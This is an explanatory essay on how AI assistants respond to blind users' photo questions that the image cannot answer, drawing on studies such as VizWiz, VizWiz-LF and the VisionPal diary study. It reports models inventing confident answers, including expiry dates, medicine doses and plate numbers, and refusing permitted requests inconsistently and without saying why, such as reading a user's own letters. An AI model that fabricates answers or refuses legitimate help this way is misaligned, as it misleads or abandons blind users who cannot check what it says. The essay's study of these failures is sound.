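# How AI assistants should tell blind users that a photo question cannot be answered

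## Blind people's photo questions and why many cannot be answered

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image. Blind and low-vision people ("blind users" here, meaning those with no sight or with sight that glasses cannot fully correct) use it for practical help. They photograph a tin, a letter or an oven with a phone, ask what they need to know, and listen to the reply. At first, sighted people supplied the replies, but many now come from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Whether a person or a model replies, a sizeable share of the photos do not contain the information needed to answer the question, and this is hard for blind users to notice.

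### One question from start to finish

*VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) introduced a talking iPhone app that sent blind people's photos and recorded questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One of the 11 blind people in its first trial took a photo and asked, "What temperature is my oven set to?" After 69 seconds, the phone read out the first answer, which said that it looked like 425 degrees but the image was difficult to see. A second worker answered 400 at 84 seconds, and a third answered 450 at 122 seconds.

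A sighted cook would look at the oven to find out, but this user had three numbers, one of them with a warning, and could not check any of them by eye.

Over the week of the trial, participants asked 82 questions, 55 of which could be answered from the photos. Seventeen photos were too blurry and nine too dark. The first reply took 133 seconds on average, 106 when the question could be answered from the photo and 170 when it could not. Bigham and colleagues judged the first reply correct in 71 of the 82 cases, but they counted "This image is too blurry" as correct when it was true.

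In Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app that uses a vision-language model, users now send a photo without a question and can ask one only after the app returns a description. For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 exchanges between Be My AI and 11 blind people, mostly from a ten-day diary of ordinary use. In the diaries, the median length of the user's side of an exchange was 10 words, and the app's was 160. Six of the 11 objected to sitting through a long description before they could get to what they wanted.

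Checking the answer is no easier than it was. One participant asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad, heard "February 2024", and rejected it only because she knew the salad could not be that old. Others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, where they had nothing to compare the answer with. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The app replied that it could see none, but a friend standing nearby could see some.

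### From crowd workers to chatbots

VizWiz was released publicly in May 2011. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that 11,045 people used it and that it gathered 72,205 questions in four years. Its weakness was that users sent a single photo and had to wait for an answer. Live video removed both problems when a sighted person was free to take the call. Be My Eyes, which launched in 2015, connects blind users with volunteers who look through the phone's camera and talk to them. In March 2026, it reported more than 1 million blind or low-vision users and over 10 million volunteers (Be My Eyes, 2026). Aira provides a similar video link to its own sighted interpreters.

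Software that described photos without human help developed alongside these services. The best-known example is Microsoft's free app Seeing AI, whose web page lists reading, describing photos and identifying products among its uses. Before vision-language models, such apps gave a short caption and could not hold a conversation. For *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) built an imitation of Seeing AI's scene describer on Microsoft's captioning software and had 16 blind and low-vision people use it for two weeks. Average satisfaction was 2.76 out of 5. In late 2024, some of the same researchers ran a similar diary study with VisionPal, an app that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the average was 4.13. The participants were different people, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gain.

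Blind people have since started using general chatbots as well as specialised apps. A table of participants in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) shows blind people using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok alongside Be My AI and Seeing AI. The newest tools describe a live camera view, so the user doesn't have to take a photo. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps others ‘see’ the world*, report on ScribeMe, an app that gives a running commentary through Meta's camera glasses. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) covers a mode of Google's chatbot that describes what an Android phone's camera has in view. A live camera may let a user discover a bad view sooner, but the user still has to turn a packet round if the wrong side is facing the camera.

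Blind users switch between human and automatic services depending on the task. In interviews by Gonzalez and colleagues, one woman was glad to identify a pair of glasses without calling her husband, and another said she would not go out of her way to ask family when she had a device that could describe the object. A third checked photos with an Aira agent or another sighted person before posting them publicly, even after Seeing AI had described them.

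### What counts as unanswerable

A question is unanswerable if nobody could work out the answer from the photo. The same question can therefore be answerable with one photo and unanswerable with another. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give the example of a cat photo, from which a viewer can answer "Is the cat asleep or awake?" because the cat's state is visible, but not "What emotion is this cat feeling right now?"

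An assistant faced with such a question can abstain, which means saying that it cannot or will not answer. It can also invent an answer that the image does not support, which researchers usually call a hallucination. When the writing in a photo was unreadable, GPT-4o in VisionPal gave answers that sounded confident instead of abstaining. That was a 2024 model with no special instructions for such cases, so the result is poor evidence about current models, but it shows why the distinction matters to someone who cannot look at the packet.

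The largest public record of unanswerable questions comes from VizWiz. Gurari and colleagues started with 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to anonymous sharing. They had workers transcribe the recordings so that no voice could identify anyone, and they removed photos showing faces, names, addresses or bank cards, along with recordings with no real question. This left 31,173 photo-question pairs. The questions came from people who wanted to know the answer, whereas earlier research collections used good pictures from the web and questions written for them by people or software.

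The original users' replies came from crowd workers, image-recognition software, Facebook, Twitter and email, which made them too varied to train or test software on. The researchers therefore collected ten new answers to each question from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They told the workers that blind people had taken the photos, and asked for a brief phrase. Workers were to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to answer from (all white, all black or too blurry), and "unanswerable" if the picture did not contain the answer. In the published examples, workers agreed on "unsuitable image" for a question about what type of pills a photo showed, and on "unanswerable" for "Who is this mail for?"

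A question counted as unanswerable if at least five of its ten replies used either phrase. By that rule, 28.63% of the questions were unanswerable. For 28% of the images, two or more workers answered "unsuitable image". The two figures are similar but use different thresholds, which matters because workers did not always agree about the same photo. The privacy check also removed some blurry photos because image processing might reveal personal details in them, so the original photos were probably slightly worse in quality than the published set.

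Recent studies give lower shares. Researchers judged 77 of the 626 questions that VisionPal's users asked, about 12%, to be unanswerable. In the Be My AI diaries, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues classed 5.49% of exchanges as unanswerable, and in another 10.44% the first photo failed but further photos settled the question. They attribute the low 5.49% figure partly to users being able to try again within one conversation. These results do not show how much, if at all, blind people's photos have improved. The diarists were few and knew that researchers would read their entries, and the Be My AI group chose which exchanges to submit. Studies also count unanswerable questions differently. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues compare their result with a figure of 7% for VizWiz, a quarter of what the ten-reply method gives.

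### What goes wrong in the photo

"Unsuitable image" does not specify what was wrong with a photo. To identify the flaws, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) re-examined 39,181 VizWiz images in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*. People had submitted about 83% of these images with a question and the rest with a request for a description. Five crowd workers viewed each image, and each either wrote a one-sentence caption or marked the content unrecognisable, then ticked every flaw they noticed. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it.

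| Label | What the workers looked for | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | Parts of necessary items are missing | 55.6% |
| Blur | The image is blurry | 41.0% |
| Rotation | The image needs turning for proper viewing | 17.5% |
| Too dark | Too little light | 5.6% |
| Too bright | Too much light | 5.3% |
| Obstruction | A finger over the lens, or another unintended object | 3.6% |
| Other | A flaw that the worker described | 0.8% |
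| Unrecognisable | Flaws too severe for a caption | 14.8% |

The shares add up to well over 100% because one photo can have several flaws. The two-vote rule also allows the same image to receive contradictory labels. About 48% of the images received a valid "no flaws" label and 55.6% received a valid label for a framing flaw, so at least a few must have both. Framing in particular seems to depend on what the viewer thinks the picture is for.

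Obstruction and bad lighting are rare but more destructive than the common flaws, and just over 40% of the images with either were unrecognisable. Rotation is common but mostly harmless, because a viewer can tilt the picture back. Only 8.3% of rotated images were unrecognisable, a lower share than in the collection as a whole. Blur and bad framing are so common that each appears in about 71% of the unrecognisable images.

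These photos are old and were taken with old phones. Gonzalez and colleagues analysed 316 newer ones for a 2024 study, and two researchers judged 290 of them to be clear. But only 162 showed the subject fully and unobstructed, and 201 were poorly lit, with problems ranging from complete darkness to a lamp behind the object that left it in silhouette. The researchers plainly judged lighting more strictly than the 2020 crowd workers did, and most of the photos showed rooms and belongings at home. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if cameras had got better at focusing but could not correct where people point them. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) criticises research for often treating low-quality images as edge cases, although they make up a significant portion of what blind people photograph.

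### When the photo is good and the answer is missing

In the 2020 study, only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions came with an unrecognisable image. In the other cases, people could tell what the photo showed, but it did not contain what the user had asked about. When the image was unrecognisable, 58.7% of the questions were unanswerable. The rest could still be answered, presumably because people can make out colours even in a quite blurry photo.

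When a photo is recognisable but the question still cannot be answered, Chiu and colleagues attribute the failure to content outside the field of view. This often happens with packaging. A photo of a carton can be sharp, well lit and centred while the date is on the side facing the table. One of the Be My AI diarists sent several photos of a yoghurt before the app found its expiry date. Another took three pictures of a razor box to get the instructions, but never captured the panel they were on and gave up. A third photographed bottles from many angles and distances and asked the app how to improve the picture, but never got a clear one.

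The question itself may be part of the problem. VizWiz users asked their questions aloud, and the recordings sometimes cut off the beginning or picked up other talk, which produced questions such as "oven set to thanks?" A listener can usually work out what that one means. "What is this?", the most common question in the 2018 dataset, is harder to answer if the photo shows a crowded shelf, because the user hasn't said which object they mean.

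Some questions cannot be answered from any photo. Even a clear photo of an unopened envelope cannot show the letter inside. Requests for measurements are almost as difficult. One diarist asked Be My AI for the dimensions of a sofa so that she could buy a cover, and another asked it to guess the depth of some snow. An ordinary photo doesn't show scale unless it includes something of known size, so a sharper picture of the sofa would not have helped, but one with a tape measure in the frame might have.

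## What a failure message can contain

A failure message is everything in an assistant's reply to a question that it cannot fully answer. An assistant asked for the dimensions of a sofa could reply in one sentence that it cannot tell. It could also describe the sofa, guess its width and ask for another picture. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, sorted the sentences of such replies by purpose, which lets us compare what people and models write when a photo is not enough to fully answer the question.

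### The VizWiz-LF dataset

Huh and colleagues called their collection VizWiz-LF, for "long-form". They started from 2,500 randomly chosen VizWiz questions with their photos, and discarded incomplete questions and ones about the VizWiz service itself. They took 150 questions of each of four types: identifying an object, describing something visible such as a colour, reading text, and a mixed group that includes questions needing outside knowledge. They kept the blurry and dark photos to see how people and models would handle them. VizWiz's crowd workers had labelled 230 of the 600 questions "unanswerable".

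Twenty freelancers with experience of describing images for blind people together wrote one reply to each of 600 questions. The researchers encouraged them to write in detail, and they spent almost four minutes on each question, compared with 36 seconds for the original crowd workers. Six vision-language models also replied to every question, bringing the total to 4,200 replies: OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, and the open models LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Chat, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The freelancers' replies averaged 41 words, GPT-4V's 73 and Gemini's 16.

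These models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind what blind users have now, so their scores are out of date. The researchers' method for analyzing the replies is less dated. None of the replies went to the people who had asked the questions, whose photos were years old by then, so the dataset can show what describers and models wrote but not whether it helped anyone.

### Eight roles for a sentence

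Three of the researchers read 100 replies and grouped the sentences by purpose, revising the groups until they had eight roles. A sentence can have up to three roles. The examples below are adapted from their codebook, where most examples are about a carton of chocolate soy milk.

| Role | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Confirms what the user has photographed | The image appears to show a carton of chocolate soy milk. |
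| Answer | Addresses the question with an answer | It expires in September 2015. |
| Answer failure | States an inability to answer the question | The expiry date is not visible in this photo. |
| Auxiliary information | Adds something the user did not ask for | The carton holds 8 fluid ounces. |
| Auxiliary failure | States an inability to give such extra information | I cannot give nutritional information because of the blur. |
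| Explanation | Gives the reasoning behind a statement | There are soybeans in the picture, so it is probably soy milk. |
| Suggestion | Recommends a better photo or another way to find out | With a clearer image, I might be able to help more. |
| Miscellaneous | Adds no new information | Let me know if you have further requests. |

Five of the researchers labelled 180 replies by hand, and GPT-4 labelled the rest, slightly less reliably.

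Some of the roles are broader than their names suggest. The codebook counts a wrong answer as an "answer", so the label covers correct readings, invented ones and tentative answers (best guesses given with their uncertainty). "Answer failure" covers abstaining for any reason. When one user asked for an expiry date, GPT-4V replied only that it was sorry and couldn't help with that request. That counts as an answer failure, although nothing in the reply shows that a problem with the photo caused the refusal.

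The label "explanation" covers both image-quality explanations, which state what in the photo prevents an answer, and the reasoning behind a guess. "Suggestion" covers retake requests, which are advice to take another photo, as well as advice to supply more information, try a different method or be careful. In one example, a reply contained an estimate of the number of video games on some shelves and a warning that the numbers were rough. The researchers labelled the warning as both a "suggestion" and an "explanation". The share of replies containing a suggestion is therefore higher than the share containing a retake request, by an unknown amount.

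### Three sources of information

Huh and colleagues also recorded where the information in each sentence came from. Image content is what the photo shows, as in "You are holding a pink bottle." Image quality is the state of the photo, such as blur or unclear details. External information is general knowledge, such as that expiry dates are usually near the top or on the side of a bottle. A sentence can draw on more than one source, and a request for a clearer picture often draws on none.

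One GPT-4V reply to the question "What is in this bottle?" shows both the roles and the sources of information. It began with a confirmation, based on image quality and image content, that the image was blurry but showed a label with the word MUSTARD. The next sentence, which Huh and colleagues label as both an answer and an explanation, described the golden-brown liquid as likely to be a type of mustard sauce. The reply then included auxiliary information from an external source, that people put mustard sauces on sandwiches and salads. It ended with a suggestion, an offer to identify the product more accurately from a clearer picture.

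That reply contains no answer failure, even though the photo was poor. The user gets a tentative answer and learns what it is based on. The sentence about sandwiches doesn't help someone who wants to know what is in the bottle. But external information can be useful when a photo fails. For example, it would help someone looking for an expiry date a good deal to know where manufacturers usually print it.

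### The non-dairy cheese

One VizWiz user photographed a package and asked, "What's the expiration date on this non dairy cheese?" Crowd workers labeled the question "unanswerable". Huh and colleagues published three of the new replies, which would have left the user in very different positions.

GPT-4V's reply contained an apology that the image was too blurry for it to read the date accurately, followed by an offer to help if the user could provide "a clearer image or the printed date". Under the codebook's definitions, the apology is an answer failure and an explanation with information about image quality, and the offer is a suggestion with no information source. The user learns not to rely on any date yet and has a reason to hold the phone steadier and try again, but doesn't learn whether the date was in the frame. The request for the printed date is useless because that is what the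 user was asking for.

Gemini's whole reply was "06 05 2023". This is an answer presented as image content, as if Gemini had read it off the package. The date is almost certainly invented, because the photo belongs to a collection published in 2018 and cheese does not keep for five years. A wrong date only a few weeks away would be harder to catch than the absurd one on the salad bag. A user who believes the date will eat the cheese or throw it out, and will have no reason to take another photo. Even a correct date in this format would leave some users unsure whether it meant 6 May or 5 June.

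The describer wrote that the date "is not visible in the image", an answer failure based on image content. The message is short and keeps the user from acting on a false date, but it gives no cause or next step. "Not visible" could mean the date is on another side of the package or is in the picture but too blurred to read. The user would have to turn the package in the first case and steady the camera in the second. Without knowing which applies, the user would probably try a few more angles or ask a sighted person.

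Taking more photos is often worthwhile. In the Be My AI diaries, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that further photos resolved 66% of cases where the information was missing or unreadable at first. The describer's user might well have tried again unprompted, and GPT-4V's user was invited to. Gemini's user would not have known there was anything to retry.

### What describers and models put in their replies

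The next table covers only the 230 questions labelled unanswerable. Each figure is the percentage of replies with at least one sentence of that kind.

| Kind of sentence | Describers | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 50 | 60 | 15 |
| Answer | 62 | 64 | 87 |
| Answer failure | 56 | 59 | 14 |
| Auxiliary information | 45 | 52 | 13 |
| Auxiliary failure | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 58 | 84 | 11 |
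| Suggestion | 27 | 63 | 7 |
| Miscellaneous | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| *Source:* image content | 77 | 82 | 84 |
| *Source:* image quality | 50 | 67 | 6 |
| *Source:* external information | 25 | 55 | 24 |

Gemini usually gave an answer and rarely admitted failure. Its replies were often a single sentence, which left little room for reasons or advice. GPT-4V gave answers and admitted failure about as often as the describers did, but it gave reasons far more often and was more than twice as likely to make a suggestion. The describers may have seen little point in asking for a new photo because nobody was going to take one. Of the other four models, Qwen-VL-Chat admitted failure in 42% of its replies, and the other three did so in 10 to 16%.

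The conference slides by Huh and colleagues show all seven replies to the question "What tablet size is it?" The describer found the picture too blurry and dark for details like writing, and asked for another with brighter light, taken from a little further away. No other reply included instructions for taking a better photo, though GPT-4V's also cited low quality and blur. Gemini's reply was that it was hard to tell exactly, followed by a
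suggestion of a size 00 capsule. LLaVA described the tablet as small, and Qwen-VL-Chat described it as large. BLIP-2 described a computer, a 7-inch device with 128 gigabytes of storage, and InstructBLIP gave two contradictory sets of measurements. If the object was a pill, a user could have come to harm by trusting any of the last five replies.

GPT-4V mentioned image quality in 67% of its replies to unanswerable questions and 56% of its replies to answerable ones, so a mention was only a weak sign that a question couldn't be answered. For the describers, the figures were 50% and 24%, which made their mentions a better sign that poor image quality had prevented an answer. Blind people who rated the replies found comments on image quality repetitive unless they explained a failure.

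GPT-4V's 59% for answer failure is one of two figures in the table that need care. In a separate test of abstention on the same questions, Huh and colleagues report that GPT-4V abstained by default on 82% of the unanswerable ones. Both analyses have GPT-4V failing on 46 or 47% of all 600 questions, so they disagree mainly about which questions it failed on. If 82% is right, GPT-4V abstained on unanswerable questions much more often than the describers did. The figures for the describers and Gemini match almost exactly across the two analyses.

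The other is the share of replies that answered an "unanswerable" question, because some of those questions had answers. One user asked for the name of an item. Six of ten crowd workers offered an answer, such as "potatoes" or "chicken pot", and four called the photo unsuitable or the question unanswerable. "Unsuitable" was still the most common single reply, and the question was recorded as unanswerable. In a sample reply given by Huh and colleagues, GPT-4V named the item as a 400-gram ready meal called Chicken Hot Pot, and it was probably right. The describers answered 99 of the 230 questions without admitting failure. Gemini's 87% must therefore include some answers that a user could have relied on, though the cheese and tablet cases suggest that many were unreliable.

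### Replies that both fail and answer

The share of the describers' replies that contain an answer and the share that contain an answer failure add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the replies must contain both. The minimum is 23% for GPT-4V and 1% for Gemini.

A message can contain both an answer failure and an answer because each sentence is labelled separately. One describer who was asked what was in a bottle said they couldn't tell. They then guessed cooking oil, because of the amber colour and the vegetables on the label, and added that it could also be apple juice or some other juice. The admission is an answer failure, and the guess is an answer with an explanation. The combination is useful because the user knows that nobody has read the label, and can open the bottle and smell for cooking oil or apple juice.

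Other replies answer part of the question. The one about the video games warned that the photo's angle and focus made an exact count impossible, then estimated 11 games on the top shelf, 30 on the middle one and 27 on the bottom one, for a total of at least 68. That is enough for a user who wants to know roughly how big the collection is, but not for one checking for a missing game.

An answer can also be too general to help. One reply to the question "What this?" described a blurry image of part of a bottle with a blue label, then explained that the quality was too poor to identify the contents with certainty. Huh and colleagues label the description of the bottle as an answer. The person holding the bottle presumably knew by touch what it was, so they learned only the colour of the label from the description.

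Mixed replies make studies hard to compare because the same reply could count as an abstention in one study and an answer in another. Huh and colleagues counted any reply with an answer-failure sentence as an abstention, including the guess about cooking oil. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) counts hedged answers, and answers that also contain a refusal, as attempted answers.

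### Counts from later models

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of all eight roles with newer models and blind people's photos. Later studies count related things. For example, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave each reply to an answerable question a single label, such as "correct", "partially incorrect" or "abstained", so the labels don't show whether a reply combined different kinds of content.

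Suresh and colleagues probably come closest to a later count. They put 900 questions about 176 images to three small open models, and sorted the replies into attempted answers, refusals citing missing visual evidence, refusals citing safety, and refusals with no clear reason. They also flagged replies that both refused and tried to answer. Without special instructions, the models attempted to answer between 65 and 86% of the questions. There were no safety refusals. About three in ten refusals from the two larger models gave no clear reason, as did nearly four in ten from the smallest.

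Fewer than 3% of these replies mixed refusal with an answer, compared with at least 23% of GPT-4V's. But the questions did not come from blind users, and about a third were subjective or philosophical, so many had little to do with the photo's quality. One method of training the models to refuse more often raised the share of mixed replies to 33% in the smallest model, so a higher refusal rate did not always come with clearer replies.

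*Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested whether stronger models could answer the part of a question that the image supports and decline the rest, as good failure messages often need to do. Some of its questions asked about both a plainly visible detail and one hidden by blur, lighting, viewpoint or an object in the way. To pass, a reply had to identify the hidden detail as inaccessible and get the visible part right. GPT-5 passed 48% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39%. Instructions on when to express uncertainty or decline raised GPT-5's score to 66% and Gemini's to 74%. Both models now have successors, and the pictures came from general image collections, so blind users may see better or worse results. Still, the gain from instructions alone suggests that the models could often write such a reply but did not do so by default.

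Role labels record only what a reply contains. The describer's reply about the cheese is labelled "answer failure", but no label marks the lack of a reason or a next step. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of assistance replies for testing AI judges, instead lists twelve kinds of fault, including leaving out evidence and failing to seek clarification. The researchers had a model insert these faults into good replies, so the totals do not show how often real assistants commit them.

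Users notice when a failure message doesn't help them fix the photo. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) describes cases in which Be My AI recognised what the user was trying to photograph and what was wrong with the image, but could not suggest how to adjust the camera. In VizWiz-LF's terms, it gave an explanation without a usable suggestion. One participant recalled a human assistant who had worked out what she wanted, guided her camera and reminded her to turn on the light.

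## Separating what the assistant cannot see from what it refuses to say

An assistant sometimes abstains even though the photo clearly shows the answer, because its developer has trained it to treat the content as private or unsafe. This is a policy refusal. If the assistant won't read out bank letters, for example, taking a sharper picture of the letter won't help the user, as it could if the first photo were too blurry to read.

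When an assistant replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," a sighted user can glance at the photo and work out whether it was unreadable or the assistant refused to answer. A blind user has only the wording of the reply, which fits both cases. Someone asking about a letter may flatten it, move to a brighter window and photograph it three more times, and get the same reply each time. Someone who has learned that the assistant refuses to read letters may just as easily give up on one that only needed more light.

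### The VisionPal diary study

The VisionPal study shows how often a model abstained in ordinary use and what it abstained on. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran it between October and December 2024 with 20 people aged 19 to 75, of whom 13 were blind and 7 had low vision. All had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. For two weeks, participants took photos with VisionPal, heard a one-sentence description of each and could ask follow-up questions. The researchers told GPT-4o to give brief descriptions useful to a blind person and added no other instructions or restrictions, so any policy refusals came from the model as OpenAI supplied it.

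Participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions across 375 conversations. About 92% of the opening descriptions contained nothing invented, but the replies to questions were much worse. The researchers judged 549 of the questions answerable from the photo and categorized the replies to those.

| Reply to an answerable question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
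| Partially correct (incomplete, but nothing false) | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partially incorrect (true and false information mixed) | 43 | 7.8% |
| Incorrect | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstained | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| No reply because of a technical failure | 18 | 3.2% |

Users got false information in reply to 22.2% of the answerable questions. They rarely seem to have noticed, since they rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. The 18 technical failures need a separate message, because the user can send the same photo again.

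The researchers thought the photo held the answer in all 59 abstentions, so they don't show that the model responds cautiously to bad photos. Some were policy refusals, and in others the model may have wrongly found the photo inadequate, but the published count doesn't separate the two.

The pattern is clearer for text. The model abstained on 28 of the 156 answerable questions about text (18%), compared with about 8% of all other answerable questions. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues attribute most of the 28 to the model classing the content as sensitive. The model tended to answer confidently when the writing was unreadable, so an abstention on a text question was, if anything, a sign that the photo was good enough. A user who responded by taking another photo had drawn a natural but wrong conclusion. The model's replies to 54 of the 156 text questions also contained something false, including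 errors in medicine doses, such as 100 mg confused with 200 mg.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not report how GPT-4o replied to the remaining 77 questions, which the photos could not answer. Their remark about unreadable text suggests that it often invented answers, but they give no count, so we cannot tell from the study how often it abstained when it should have. The 10.8% is also not comparable with GPT-4V's 82% in VizWiz-LF, which was measured on unanswerable questions. Newer models may well refuse less than GPT-4o did.

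### Uneven refusals

Blind people's photos regularly include sensitive content. It appeared in 91 of the 551 diary entries, about one in six, mostly as medical or financial papers, personal details and faces. VisionPal handled it inconsistently. It gave one man with low vision a complete transcription of a letter about his salary payments, but refused when another asked for similar details from his post.

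The model's responses to questions about appearance were no more predictable. It refused a 19-year-old woman several times when she asked about gender or eye colour, while two other participants got descriptions of their own appearance without difficulty. One man's request read "Discord a man there", presumably a slip for "describe", and the mistake seems to have prevented a refusal. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues conclude that a request's content, its phrasing and the photo's composition all influenced whether the model abstained.

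The advice that a new photo can't overcome a policy refusal holds only if the model applies the rule consistently. With a model like this one, a second attempt may succeed by luck, and users who discover that will reasonably keep trying. This takes them more effort, and the rule protects nobody because anyone persistent enough can get round it.

In one case from the VizWiz-LF dataset, a policy refusal probably hid the fact that the photo was bad. A user asked for the make, model and licence-plate number of a car. GPT-4V identified a Chevrolet Corvette but declined to give the number, on the grounds that plates are personal data and people should not share them online. This was a fairly good refusal because it answered part of the question, named the part being withheld and gave a reason.

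But the human describer in the same set, collected by Huh and colleagues, found the plate blurry and could make out only what seemed to be four white numbers on blue. Gemini gave the number as 367WMD, which does not fit that description. The three replies also named three different makes or models of car. If the describer was right, nobody could have read the plate from that photo. GPT-4V's user would have assumed that the plate was legible, and might have sent the photo to a friend or volunteer before finding out that it wasn't.

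### Why developers refuse

The reasons for refusing are different for faces, documents and medicines. For faces, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's pre-release testing, cites privacy, the laws on analysing faces, and the risk of biased descriptions. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, state sensitive traits such as age or race, or draw conclusions that a picture can't support, such as someone's personality. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person.

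Privacy is a serious concern because people in the background of a photo haven't agreed to be identified. An assistant that named strangers for blind users would also name them for stalkers, since it can't reliably tell the two apart. Documents raise a similar problem, because the assistant can't know whether a photographed letter belongs to the user.

With medicines, the concern is that the assistant will make a mistake. Be My Eyes warned users of Be My AI not to rely on it to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. Medical experts who tested GPT-4V found that it could interpret the same scan correctly on one occasion and wrongly on another, and OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function. VisionPal misread doses a year later, which supports the warning about prescriptions. But refusing to read a medicine label protects the user rather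 than a third party, so the user has a stronger claim to decide whether to take the risk. The diary study gives no example of VisionPal refusing to read a medicine label, and VisionPal did read out medical labels that included participants' full names.

The system card also helps explain why refusals became so uninformative. For a photo of a person with the question "What is this person's personality type?", OpenAI wanted the model to reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." When it measured refusal style, it counted only short refusals as correct. On questions that called for unsupported conclusions about people, further training raised the share with the correct style from 7.5% to 50%. A sighted user loses little from this brevity because they can see that the photo is fine, but a blind user needs to be told that taking another photo won't help.

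### What blind users lose

During the trial of Be My AI in 2023, testers repeatedly asked for physical descriptions of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that a sighted person gets this information by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror. *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), a notice to users that Be My Eyes published a week before the system card appeared, explained that OpenAI's software might blur faces or omit descriptions of them. It accepted the privacy considerations as legitimate but called the result frustrating and disappointing for blind users. OpenAI was by then working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. OpenAI left open the wider question of whether visually impaired people should get special consideration in such rules.

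The argument that assistants should tell blind users what sighted people can see plainly covers a companion's expression, the colour of a child's eyes and the number plate of a waiting taxi. It doesn't cover a stranger's name, which sighted passers-by can't learn from a face either. Recognising a friend across a room is a harder case. Sighted people do it all the time, but an assistant would need a stored record of the friend's face, and the friend may not have agreed to that. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do, but it didn't claim to have found one.

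Refusing to read a private document can defeat the purpose of protecting privacy. The user still needs to know what it says and will have to show it to someone, perhaps a relative who then learns their salary or a volunteer they have never met. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues similarly point out that blind people may struggle to get this information privately if they have to ask a sighted person. The refusal also doesn't keep the document from the company running the model, because the app has already sent the photo.

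One proposal is for apps to warn users about sensitive content without blocking access to it. In the proposal's example, the assistant mentions that an address is in view and suggests moving the camera down to the body of the letter, unless the user wants the address read as well. The warning is useful because a blind person may not know that the address, or a bank card lying beside the letter, is in the picture. The user, who is probably the letter's owner, still decides what is read.

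### Developers' rules in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's written rules have since moved closer to that position on documents. In its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to transform or analyse user-supplied material on request, even if the material is sensitive. In one example, a user supplies a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI marks the reply "Sorry, I can't do that" as a violation, because the assistant should assume that the user has the right to share the file.

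According to OpenAI's *Model Spec*, transforming content adds little risk when the user already has access to it. Strictly, a blind person holding a printed letter doesn't have access to its words. But the sensible comparison is with a sighted person holding the same letter, so the rule should cover reading it aloud. The *Model Spec*'s second reason, that other tools can do many of these transformations anyway, applies directly. Seeing AI, for example, reads printed text, so a chatbot's refusal mostly sends the user to another app.

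OpenAI's document also states that an assistant that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly, then carry out the rest of the request where possible. In an example about a user's grip on a kitchen knife, OpenAI counts a reply that only recommends professional guidance as unhelpful. By analogy, "ask your pharmacist" would be a poor reply to someone who wants to know what is printed on a bottle, though it would be good advice to add once the assistant has read the label. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully follow the document, so a written rule is weak evidence of what a user will hear.

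The rules on faces remain stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid building facial recognition databases without consent and using biometric data to identify people remotely and in real time in public spaces. They also forbid classifying individuals by their personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. An app can still tell a user that the woman at the door has grey hair and is smiling, but whether it may state a stranger's apparent race or gender is less clear. The policies also restrict inferring people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That restriction could prevent an app from telling a blind teacher whether a pupil looks confused, which a sighted colleague could see without help.

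OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, which might help an app such as Be My Eyes. But it gives national security as its example and doesn't mention accessibility. Its latest revision, the *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), lists changes on model training, young people and high-stakes uses, but none on faces or private images.

In 2025, OpenAI prohibited using its services to provide tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The 2026 version applies the rule to those who build or offer AI tools that give others such advice. Neither version seems to prevent an assistant from reading out a printed dose, which is the same for everyone who picks up the bottle, but telling a particular user whether to take it could count as tailored advice.

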